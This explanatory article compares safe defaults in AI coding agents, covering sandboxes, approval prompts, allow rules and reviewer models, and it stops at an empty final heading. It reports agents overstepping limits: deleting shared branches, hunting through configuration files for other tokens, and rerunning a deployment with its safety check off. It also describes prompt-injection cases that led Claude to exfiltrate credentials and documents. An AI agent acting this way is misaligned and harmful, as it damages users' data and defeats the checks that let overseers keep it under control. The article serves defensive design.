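# Safe defaults in commercial AI coding agents and other AI agent products

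## What is a safe default in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. A chatbot asked about a broken program gives advice, while a coding agent edits the program's files and runs the result. Agents have many settings that control how much they may do on their own, and each setting has a default value that applies unless the user changes it. A default is safe to the extent that it limits damage to users who leave it unchanged, both when the model makes a mistake and when an outsider tries to steer it.

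The possible harm depends on where the agent runs. A local coding agent runs its commands on the developer's own machine, which also holds private keys, other projects and logged-in accounts. A cloud coding agent runs them on a machine the vendor manages.

### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "open this file". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. The software around the model receives the request and checks whether it is allowed. If it is, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before writing its next request. *Unrolling the Codex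 agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call, and one instruction can set off hundreds of calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how an agent handles a request to fix some failing tests. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the software returns three failures. The model then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports that it has finished. The software carries out five tool calls in response to the user's one-sentence request.

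Ordinary software checks each call before it runs, so the check can work regardless of what the model has concluded. If the software refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as the call's result, and the loop continues. The model typically then tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Whether the other approach is safer than the first depends on what else the defaults allow.

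### Mistakes, overreach and prompt injection

Defaults guard against two sources of harm, and the first is the agent itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from an internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live production database. Some errors are simple mistakes, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. Others are overreach, where the agent understands the goal but does more to achieve it than the user would allow. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. Another saw a deployment fail a safety check and ran it again with the check switched off. The log includes no rates, so it doesn't show how common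 these failures are. Anthropic's list of threats also includes a model that pursues a goal of its own, and the remedy is the same because blocking an action works whatever led to it.

Prompt injection, the second source, is text in a file, web page or message that an agent treats as instructions although its user did not write it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it. David C traces the weakness to how language models work. Engineers could fix SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, because a database can keep instructions and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece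 of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that designers should focus on limits outside the model that hold even after an attack succeeds.

Recent experiments fit that view, showing that training can reduce successful prompt injections without eliminating them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a method, from researchers at three universities, that trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in under half a percent of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 test tasks. The researchers used small models and chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the 10% figure is not an estimate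 for commercial products.

For someone choosing defaults, the main difference between a mistaken agent and an attacker is that the attacker can keep trying. A rule against a dangerous command will often stop an agent that issues it by mistake, but an attacker can look for a wording the rule does not cover.

### Older principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for computer security, two of which apply directly to agents.

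Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless a listed condition permits it, rather than allow access unless a listed condition forbids it. The reason is that omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. When a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, the system refuses it and someone soon complains. An omission from a list of prohibitions lets through something the system should have stopped, and in normal use nobody may notice. A coding agent follows the principle if it asks before running any command outside an approved list, and reverses it if it runs everything except commands listed as dangerous.

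Least privilege, the second principle, holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. An agent fixing a test needs the project folder, but rarely the developer's email or the keys to the company's servers. David C reports a stricter version for agents, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In that version, a model processing someone's text should have its permissions reduced to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the permissions one would give the stranger. Few people would accept an assistant that limited, which suggests that ordinary use departs far from the principle.

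Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, meant to make room for human judgment. Agents now apply such rules many times a day when they ask for permission. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough for people to use correctly out of habit. Strict defaults can fail that test by prompting too often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites earlier research in which users swamped with prompts granted more permissions than they should have.

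Government guidance calls on software vendors to put these ideas into practice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and counterparts in twelve other countries updated a joint guide in October 2023, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* carries its text. The agencies call a product "secure by default" if it resists common attacks out of the box, with no extra steps or charge. They object to the "hardening guide", which tells customers how to make a product safe after buying it, because many customers never learn that it exists. They want vendors to ship the safe configuration with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing each setting. They also want a product in an unsafe state to keep reminding its owner, as a car chimes when a seat belt is unfastened.

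The agencies explicitly apply the guide to AI systems, though they wrote it before agents were common. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released follow-up guidance on adopting agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance recommends strict control of privileges, isolation, and human approval for high-impact actions.

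### Do people keep the defaults?

Defaults matter more if users don't change them. The best-known evidence that they don't is informal. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) recalls asking people to send in their Microsoft Word settings file. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, so nearly everyone worked without it. Users told Spool's team that Microsoft must have had a reason for turning it off. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a placeholder, and nobody had replaced them with the intended values.

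By contrast, an older study, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996), found that 92% of its participants had customised the program in some way, mostly to suit how they worked. The heaviest users customised it most. Spool's own data also contain an exception that matters for coding agents, whose main users are programmers. Programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40% of them.

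Both studies are old, and neither looked at security settings. Together, they suggest that people change settings that get in their way and leave the ones they never notice. If the same is true of agents, users might switch off a prompt that interrupts them every few minutes, but could leave permission to read every file on the disk in place for years because it never interrupts them. Overly loose defaults would then tend to last longer than overly strict ones, though this has not been tested for agents.

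### Four questions for comparing products

Vendors don't share a vocabulary for their settings, so two settings with similar names may do different things. Four questions clear up most of this confusion. The first two come from the slides for UT Austin's course *Permissions and sandboxing*, which treat every permission system as an answer to them.

A sandbox sets the firmest limits on what an agent can reach, because the operating system or a virtual machine restricts access to files and the network regardless of what the model does. A rule inside the agent's own software is weaker. For example, UT Austin's slides note that a rule barring the agent's file-reading tool from a folder of keys does not stop a shell command from printing the same keys. A sandbox may not cover every tool, however. Bolin notes that, as of January 2026, the one in OpenAI's coding agent covered only the built-in shell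 tool, and tools from other suppliers had to enforce their own limits. The risks also vary by type of agent. Kim and colleagues see unauthorised code execution as a primary risk for coding agents, while browser agents, which read pages written by anyone, are especially open to prompt injection and data theft.

An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. An allow rule is a stored permission that lets matching actions run without a prompt. Before the user has written any rules, the default determines which actions require a prompt.

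Until recently, when an agent needed approval for an action, the user always decided whether to allow it. Some products now leave that decision to a reviewer model, a second model that allows or blocks the action. Willison (2026) reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic made this the default for new sessions on most plans of its coding agent from 14 August 2026. Two products can therefore check the same actions but differ in whether a person sees them.

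**What can be undone?** Developers keep their code under version control, which records each saved state, so a bad edit to a tracked file is usually easy to reverse, while a sent email is not. Being able to undo mistakes can justify looser limits in other respects. The UT Austin instructor shows students his own configuration, which lets the agent run any command that doesn't match one of about twenty forbidden patterns. He accepts the risk because he keeps copies of everything he cares about on a remote server and reviews each change. He warns students not to start with this configuration because the protection comes from his habits, not the settings.

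### One task under four defaults

Suppose a developer asks a local coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent makes a series of requests that each follow sensibly from the one before. The agent runs the tests, finds that a library is missing, and asks to download it. The test then needs a database login, so the agent asks to read a credentials file in the developer's home folder. It then tries to upload the fix to the team's shared repository, which rejects the upload because a colleague has added work in the meantime. The agent asks to force-push, which would replace the shared history with the local version and discard the colleague's work.

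The table compares four simplified defaults. In the first, the agent has no sandbox and asks the user before every command. In the second, the agent runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and asks before anything leaves it. The third has a reviewer model and no sandbox. The last is full-access mode, with no prompts or sandbox.

| Step | Ask the user | Sandbox, network closed | Reviewer model | Full access |
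|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Prompt | Runs inside the limits | Probably allows | Runs |
| Download a package | Prompt | Fails, then prompt | Allows if the project already lists the package; otherwise may block | Runs |
| Read the credentials file | Prompt for a shell command; perhaps none for the file-reading tool | Succeeds unless the sandbox hides the file | Should block, if the request reaches the reviewer | Runs |
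| Force-push | Prompt | Fails, then prompt | Should block unless the user asked for it | Runs |

Without a sandbox, an allow rule for running the tests lets any code in the project run with the developer's own permissions, because tests are programs and the agent may have just edited them. Most users would soon write such a rule, since running the tests looks harmless. The same command can run unattended in a sandbox, because the sandbox's limits also apply to whatever the command starts.

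The download brings in code from strangers, and some packages run code as soon as they are installed. Blocking network access prevents this, but it also blocks every legitimate installation, so the user will see the prompt often. A network allowlist, which is a list of the internet addresses that commands may contact, can allow only the main package libraries, but it doesn't block bad packages within them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes the security firm Ox Security's examination of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The firm found that malicious code remained a major threat and that planted instructions for agents were even more common in some collections.

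Reading the credentials file changes nothing on the machine, so software that sorts actions by whether they modify anything will allow it, sometimes before a reviewer model sees it. But the loop adds the file's contents to the conversation, which goes to the model's provider with the next request, and any later command with network access could send the contents elsewhere. Nobody can undo the read, so the developer can only cancel the keys and issue new ones.

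The sandbox blocks the force-push only while the network is closed. Once an allowlist admits the team's repository, the operating system allows the connection whether the upload adds to the history or erases part of it. To stop the force-push, a person, a reviewer model or the repository's own server has to check what the command would do. If they all let it through, the colleague's work can be recovered only if someone still has a copy.

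## What can a coding agent reach on the developer's machine by default?

A command run by a local coding agent can normally read, change and send anything the developer's own account can, like any other program the developer runs, unless the agent's software restricts it first. OpenAI's Codex restricted commands with a sandbox by default as of May 2026, and so did Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, as of October. In both sandboxes, a command can still read most of the files on the machine by default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that users must turn on, and some open-source agents have none.

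### How a sandbox confines a command

Whenever a program tries to open a file or a network connection, the operating system checks whether to allow it. A sandbox makes these checks stricter for one command and every program it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit the limits. If a test starts a script that tries to delete the developer's photos, the operating system blocks the script just as it would block the test. The agent's software therefore doesn't have to predict what a command will do from its wording.

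The mechanism differs between operating systems. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of Codex 0.144.1, released in July 2026. On Linux, Codex starts each command through Bubblewrap, a tool that gives the command a restricted view of the machine. The command can see the whole disk but can change only the permitted folders. It can't see other running programs and has no network connection. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks some of the requests a program can make to the core of the system.

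Codex uses Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandbox, and supplies a profile of what the command may and may not do. Cursor also chose Seatbelt. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains that containers would have limited Cursor to Linux programs, and that virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but major applications such as Chrome still depend on it.

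Windows has been the hardest of the three systems to sandbox. Codex starts commands there with a restricted token, a cut-down version of the record Windows uses to determine what a program may do. OpenAI warned that an early, experimental version of this sandbox couldn't prevent changes in folders that every user of the machine could write to. As of February 2026, Cursor had no native Windows sandbox and ran its Linux one inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. According to Haugland, this is because Windows' existing sandboxing tools suit browsers better than general programming tools.

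### The default limits in Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's defaults as of late May 2026. When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends a preset called Auto. Under Auto, commands can change files in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`) but have no network access. Codex asks the user before it edits a file outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network.

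In a folder without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, where it can read files and answer questions but needs approval to edit anything or run commands. This is probably because a bad edit there may be impossible to reverse. Depending on the setup, Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted. By July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* listed read-only, workspace, and full access as its three built-in profiles.

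Web search works separately from the network limit on commands. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to put instructions on a page and have an agent read them soon afterwards. The index can still contain hostile text, so OpenAI advises users to treat the results as untrusted. A user who chooses full-access mode to avoid approval prompts also loses the sandbox, and search switches to live results by default.

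The setting that gives commands network access lets them contact any address. A separate feature restricts them to an allowlist, but it is off by default and has no effect unless network access is on. A developer who only wants to install packages can therefore unintentionally give commands access to the whole internet by changing one setting. If the allowlist is also on, commands can't reach any outside address until the user lists one.

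### Protected paths

A workspace contains some files that other programs later run or take instructions from. If a sandboxed command could change those files, it could get its own code to run outside the sandbox.

Git, the version-control system most developers use, keeps its records in a folder named `.git`. That folder can also hold hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at set moments, such as just before it records a commit. If a malicious package adds a hook during a sandboxed test run, Git will run it with the developer's full permissions the next time the developer commits from an ordinary terminal. The agent's own settings folder poses a similar problem. According to Anthropic, a command that could edit Claude Code's configuration could grant itself permissions or add a hook or connector that runs outside the sandbox. Code added to shell startup files could also run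 outside the sandbox, because those files run whenever the developer opens a terminal.

Vendors therefore make certain paths inside writable folders read-only. Codex does this for all of `.git` and for two agent configuration folders, `.codex` and `.agents`. Protecting `.git` also keeps a careless command from damaging the project's history, but it means that an ordinary commit, which writes to `.git`, has to run outside the sandbox.

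Of Git's files, Cursor protects only the hooks and the configuration file, so a sandboxed command can commit but can also damage the local history. As of October 2026, Cursor also protects the `.vscode` editor folder, its own sensitive configuration files, and the file that tells the agent what to ignore. The profile that Haugland published in February blocked writes to Cursor's settings folder but not to some of its subfolders, including those for rules and skills. Rules and skills are instructions for the agent, so a sandboxed command could have added instructions there for a later session to follow.

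Claude Code has two lists of protected paths. The sandbox's list covers Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files, editor folders, and most of Claude Code's own settings, including skills. User rules can't exempt a path from it, and the only way to lift the protection is to switch off the sandbox's file limits altogether. But the sandbox is off by default, so most users depend on the permission system's list. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives that list as ten folders and more than 30 files, including the configuration files of package managers and build tools. Allow rules can't approve changes to these paths in advance. In most modes, a person or a reviewer model has to approve the changes, while full-access mode allows them without approval.

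The permission list is longer than the sandbox's but easier to bypass by accident. Claude Code checks a tool request against the permission list before the tool runs, so the check doesn't cover what an approved test run then writes. The sandbox's list applies while the tests are running. A similar check covers commands that would erase the home folder, the working folder or the whole disk. Allow rules can't approve these deletions, and Claude Code asks about them even in full-access mode.

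### Cursor and Claude Code compared with Codex

The table shows what a command can reach once it is running. It leaves out the checks that a product makes beforehand.

| Product and date | Can change | Can connect to | Can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, May 2026 | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Nothing | Almost everything |
| Cursor 3.23, October 2026 | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Cursor's built-in list of package and code sites | Almost everything |
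| Claude Code with its sandbox on, October 2026 | Working folder and a temporary folder, except protected paths | Nothing until a person, rule or reviewer model allows it | Almost everything |
| Claude Code by default, October 2026; OpenCode 1.17.18 and Pi 0.80.6, July 2026 | Anything the developer can | Anything the developer can | Anything the developer can |

Cursor introduced a sandbox in version 2.0 because broad allow rules were giving agents more permission than the company wanted, according to its announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*. Even a rule for `find`, which searches for files, could give them too much. Instead of writing ever finer rules, Cursor ran commands in a sandbox without network access, at first only on macOS. Cursor's *Run Modes* says that the recommended default since version 3.6, released on 29 May 2026, is a mode that runs shell commands in the sandbox when they can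 work there and has a reviewer model check most other commands.

Cursor's default network setting lets the sandbox reach a built-in allowlist of almost 100 entries, although Cursor describes the sandbox's network access as "blocked by default". Many entries are package libraries, so the agent can install packages without stopping. The list also includes GitHub, GitLab, Google's main domain and several cloud storage services. Anyone can open an account on some of these sites, so stolen data could be sent to them as well as code downloaded from them. Codex's default is stricter because it has no such list.

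Claude Code's sandbox is available on macOS, Linux and WSL2 but not on native Windows. Without it, a command that passes the permission check runs with the developer's full access. When a user turns the sandbox on, its network allowlist starts empty, which is stricter than Cursor's default.

Turning the sandbox on doesn't guarantee that it will run. If a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, which is the opposite of failing safe. Users can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. Codex handles a missing Bubblewrap on Linux more cautiously, by showing a warning and trying a bundled substitute. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that agents' sandboxes may fall back silently inside containers, which often lack the system features they need.

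### A source-code study of eleven agents

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents instead of relying on vendors' documentation, which covers only what vendors choose to describe. They read about four million lines, at fixed versions from July 2026. They chose the agents for their variety in design, maturity and market position, and compared seven parts of each, including permissions and sandboxing. They had examined eight of the eleven in April, so they could see what had changed.

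Claude Code's source isn't public, so the study used a copy that circulated after the source was exposed in March 2026. The version on sale in July may differ. The sandbox in that copy was optional, which agrees with Anthropic's documentation from October.

Two of the eleven, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, had built-in sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows. Five had none of their own: Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Pi. Another three could run commands in a container or a similar environment. Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, among the most of any feature in the set.

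Barbaste and colleagues also tested their earlier suspicion that sandboxing is linked to a product's size. In their April edition, the two largest agents were the only ones with sandboxes for all three systems. The July edition added Hermes, with about 642,000 lines of code, and OpenCode, with about 578,000, and neither has an operating-system sandbox of its own. Much of the safety effort in Hermes goes into scanning for prompt injection and blocking dangerous commands. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that developers choose whether to include a sandbox and that a product's size doesn't determine it. These two agents show that large agents don't always have sandboxes, but eleven hand-picked products can't establish how size and sandboxing relate across the market. Reading the code can also confirm only that a mechanism exists, not how well it withstands attack.

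**Gemini CLI** 0.50.0 asks the user about each tool call in its default mode. Its sandbox has separate file and network policies for different modes, and it removes likely passwords and keys from a command's environment variables, the named values that programs inherit when they start. The study describes what this sandbox can do but doesn't establish whether a new user's session starts in it. Google ended Gemini CLI for consumers on 18 June 2026 but kept it for business customers with a licence. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which became generally available in February 2026, are both closed source, so outsiders can't check their limits by reading the code. The study covers neither.

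OpenCode takes nearly the opposite approach to Codex. It allows almost everything inside the project folder without asking. It prompts when the agent tries to reach a folder outside the project, repeats itself in a loop, or tries to read a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. OpenCode breaks each shell command into its parts and checks whether any file path leads outside the project. This catches a command that names a folder outside the project, but a test script can open the same folder without a prompt because OpenCode checks only the command's text. In the earlier example of a failing test, the force-push would probably also run without a prompt, because it names no outside folder.

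### What a sandbox leaves open

The largest gap in the default sandboxes is that commands can read secrets. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users must name each one. In version 3.23, on 1 October 2026, Cursor added a setting that limits reading to the workspace, but did not make it the default. OpenAI describes a way to make chosen files unreadable in Codex, but in April 2026 Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that Codex could read almost anything on the computer whatever the configuration. Later versions of Codex may behave differently.

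Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task and asked the employee to run it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate. Anthropic says the model had little reason for suspicion because the instruction came from its own user. Hiding the file or blocking the outside address would have stopped the theft whatever the model concluded. By default, Codex would have allowed the read but blocked the upload unless someone approved it. Claude Code has no operating-system limit on either step by default, so stopping the theft would depend on its permission check.

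File limits and network limits also depend on each other. When Anthropic launched the sandbox in October 2025, it explained that without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out private keys, and that without file limits, the agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

An allowlist can let data out even when it works as designed. Anthropic reports that in Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, a planted file led Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist let the upload through because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now treats each allowed address as permission to use everything the site offers, including uploads, and by that standard Cursor's built-in list permits a great deal.

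Some tools run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, so hiding a file from sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Hooks and local connectors run with the user's full access. Bolin noted that Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools from other suppliers either. Codex always asks before a connector takes an action that the connector labels as destructive, but it may not ask if a destructive action lacks that label.

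Some commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the rerun, so a rule written to avoid a prompt can also let the command run outside the sandbox. In Cursor, a reviewer model decides whether to allow such reruns. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in its own design. Software outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can lead to an exception. Cowork's original design had no such outside process, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine.

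### Pi's case against partial sandboxes

Pi, an open-source agent with a deliberately small core, has no built-in sandbox, and its developers cite gaps of this kind as a reason. As of version 0.80.6, its built-in tools run without prompts and with the user's full permissions. In security documentation quoted by Barbaste and colleagues, the developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They also write that Pi can't protect against prompt injection through a project's instruction files. Users who want isolation can install an extension that adds Anthropic's open-source sandbox or a small virtual machine. Pi asks whether the user trusts a project before loading its settings and extensions, but the developers don't present this as a sandbox.

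The argument has some force, since a developer who turns on Claude Code's sandbox could easily assume that it covers connectors and file tools. But it applies best to checks inside the agent's own software. The operating system enforces Codex's limits on a running command, even when Codex has misjudged what that command will do. And a partial sandbox that stops an agent from deleting files outside the project still does so when the user overestimates what it covers.

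The disagreement is about whether false confidence makes users careless enough to cancel out that benefit, and the study doesn't test this. Pi's approach also relies on people adding protection themselves. Given Spool's data, programmers may well do so, but anyone who doesn't has no protection from their own agent's mistakes.

### Why vendors hesitate to make strict sandboxes the default

Ordinary programming work often needs access that a strict sandbox denies. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice for Claude Code includes many examples. Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect from inside it, even to an allowed address. On macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH, a common way to connect to shared repositories. The usual remedy is to run the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has full access.

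Some machines can't run the sandbox without extra setup. Recent versions of Ubuntu Linux block a feature that Bubblewrap needs. A container may block it too, in which case OpenAI suggests running Codex in full-access mode and relying on the container for isolation. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login. On Cursor's forum, a user of version 2.5.20 complained that the sandbox had appeared without being requested and cut the agent off from a remote server. In threads there from May 2026, users reported that the sandbox failed to start on Linux and macOS. These posts aren't enough to tell how common such problems are.

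Agents also need to be told about the limits. Haugland reports that Cursor's agents at first kept retrying a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to recommend asking for permission. The agents then recovered from blocked commands much better.

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* argues that operating-system sandboxes are the wrong design because they confine the agent but not the tools it needs, so the agent constantly needs access to the main machine. Docker promotes containers that hold both the agent and its tools. It has a commercial interest in that solution, but the incompatibilities on Anthropic's list support its criticism.

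Despite these drawbacks, a sandbox can save users time. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can run commands inside it without asking for approval. Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures come from vendors promoting their own feature, and Haugland doesn't say whether the two groups of Cursor agents were doing similar work. Still, the figures suggest that the inconvenience comes mainly from the commands that fail, rather than from the sandbox as a whole.

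Vendors have responded to those failures in different ways. OpenAI keeps the network closed, even though this leads to more requests to leave the sandbox. Cursor allows network access to everything on its long allowlist so that installing a package doesn't interrupt the work. Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default. A stricter default could backfire if it breaks so many tasks that users switch to full-access mode, which in Codex and Cursor removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

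## Which actions need a person's approval, and how carefully do people review them?

Coding agents differ widely in how often they ask for approval. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most edits and commands. Codex asks only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox, and GitHub's Copilot has separate rules for commands, web addresses and files. Claude Code users approve nearly all the requests they see, and about half of its terminal users have written rules that stop some requests from appearing. Surveys and experiments suggest that people often approve without much thought, though a high approval rate doesn't prove it.

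### When each agent asks

In Manual mode, Claude Code can read project files and run a fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without asking. It needs the user's approval for most other commands, edits and network requests. Manual mode used to be the default. As of November 2026, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards, so a reviewer model now handles most approval requests that used to go to the user. Users still get these prompts if they choose Manual mode or if auto mode isn't available for their session.

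Users can also choose when to review the agent's work. In accept-edits mode, the agent changes files in the working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. The agent can also run common file commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, then waits for the user to approve it or request changes.

Codex relies on its sandbox to limit approval prompts. By default, it asks only before the agent goes outside the workspace or uses the network. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), from September 2026, recommends this mode for most tasks. OpenAI also offers a stricter policy that automatically runs only known-safe read operations. Another policy turns prompts off but can keep the sandbox on.

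*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and so needed no prompt. The other 720, about one in 14, would have interrupted the user.

Copilot's default permission level in the VS Code editor, Manual permissions, sorts actions by type. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, as of November 2026 common read-only commands run automatically at this level, while risky ones such as `rm` need approval. Permission to edit a file is separate from permission to read it, and approval for one website doesn't extend to its subdomains. Users could easily miss that sessions in a worktree, a second working copy of the project, always use the "Allow all" level instead, which requires no approval.

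Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, first asks whether the user trusts the folder it starts in. In its manual mode, it runs read-only operations automatically but requires approval for tools that can change the system or contact a web address. It identifies file paths and web addresses by searching the text of a shell command, so it can miss some. Google's Gemini CLI is closer to Claude Code's Manual mode, since the version that Barbaste and colleagues examined asks about each tool call by default.

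Sorting actions by type can still produce many approval prompts. When Visual Studio Magazine (2026) tried VS Code's default mode in March, the agent stopped nine times in one test and 13 times in another, partly because it asked for approval again each time it checked a word count.

### Allow once, allow always and deny

A prompt usually lets the user choose how long an approval lasts. When Claude Code prompts for approval to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user chooses to stop being asked, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that repository, according to Anthropic. Approvals for file edits expire when the session ends.

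In VS Code, "Allow Once" is the default choice for commands, web pages and files, and a menu offers longer approvals. Copilot CLI's session-long approval may cover more than users expect. In GitHub's example, a user lets the agent delete one named file and approves the tool for the rest of the session. The agent can then run any `rm` command without asking, including one that deletes everything in the folder.

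Refusing a single request has less effect than writing a deny rule. In Claude Code, a plain "no" normally stops the agent's turn. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. A deny rule blocks every matching request in every mode, and a more specific allow rule can't override it. Deny rules also take priority in GitHub's Copilot CLI, even when the user has allowed everything else. VS Code's nearest equivalent, setting a terminal command to `false`, is weaker. It only makes the command require approval, and Copilot can let a read-only or sandboxed command through before it checks the setting.

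These command rules work by matching text. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and runs it without a prompt only if every part qualifies. But the agent can often write the same command in a form the rule doesn't match, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form the agent usually produces and isn't a security boundary around the program. Microsoft gives a similar warning about automatic approval in VS Code's terminal.

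### Why a rule for Python allows almost anything

A user who has a single harmless script in mind may allow every command that begins with `python`. That rule also covers any Python code the agent writes later, because Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Such code can delete files, read private keys, contact a server or start a program that the user has never allowed.

Commands that run a project's own scripts through a package manager have much the same effect, because the agent can edit those scripts first. Claude Code limits some of these risks. A general allow rule for the search command `find` doesn't cover uses that delete files or start other programs. Claude Code also suspends allow rules for interpreters and package-manager scripts in auto mode until the user leaves that mode, but a rule for Python still applies in Manual mode.

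In Codex, the main danger of such a rule is that it can bypass the sandbox. OpenAI describes rules as a way to allow commands outside the sandbox, so a rule for `python` can exempt all Python code from the sandbox's limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start another Codex session in full-access mode.

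### What the approval figures can show

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in an earlier Anthropic article. A quarter of interactive sessions started in full-access mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

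As of June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a shell allow rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything if the percentages are of all active users, and about half did if they are of rule writers.

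An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should have been refused. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads everything and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything without reading it. OpenAI's reviewer model approved 713 of the 720 requests in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, or 99%, even though it examined every one.

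Anthropic points out that users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. So users do push back on some requests, but the two kinds of request are very different. Rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes to it, often for reasons unrelated to safety. A request to run tests gives the user much less to disagree with.

The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. Users in full-access mode see hardly any, and allow rules remove many routine requests. The remaining requests should therefore need more thought than average, which makes the figure somewhat more worrying. Anthropic tested attention more directly by planting a dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it.

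### How developers say they decide

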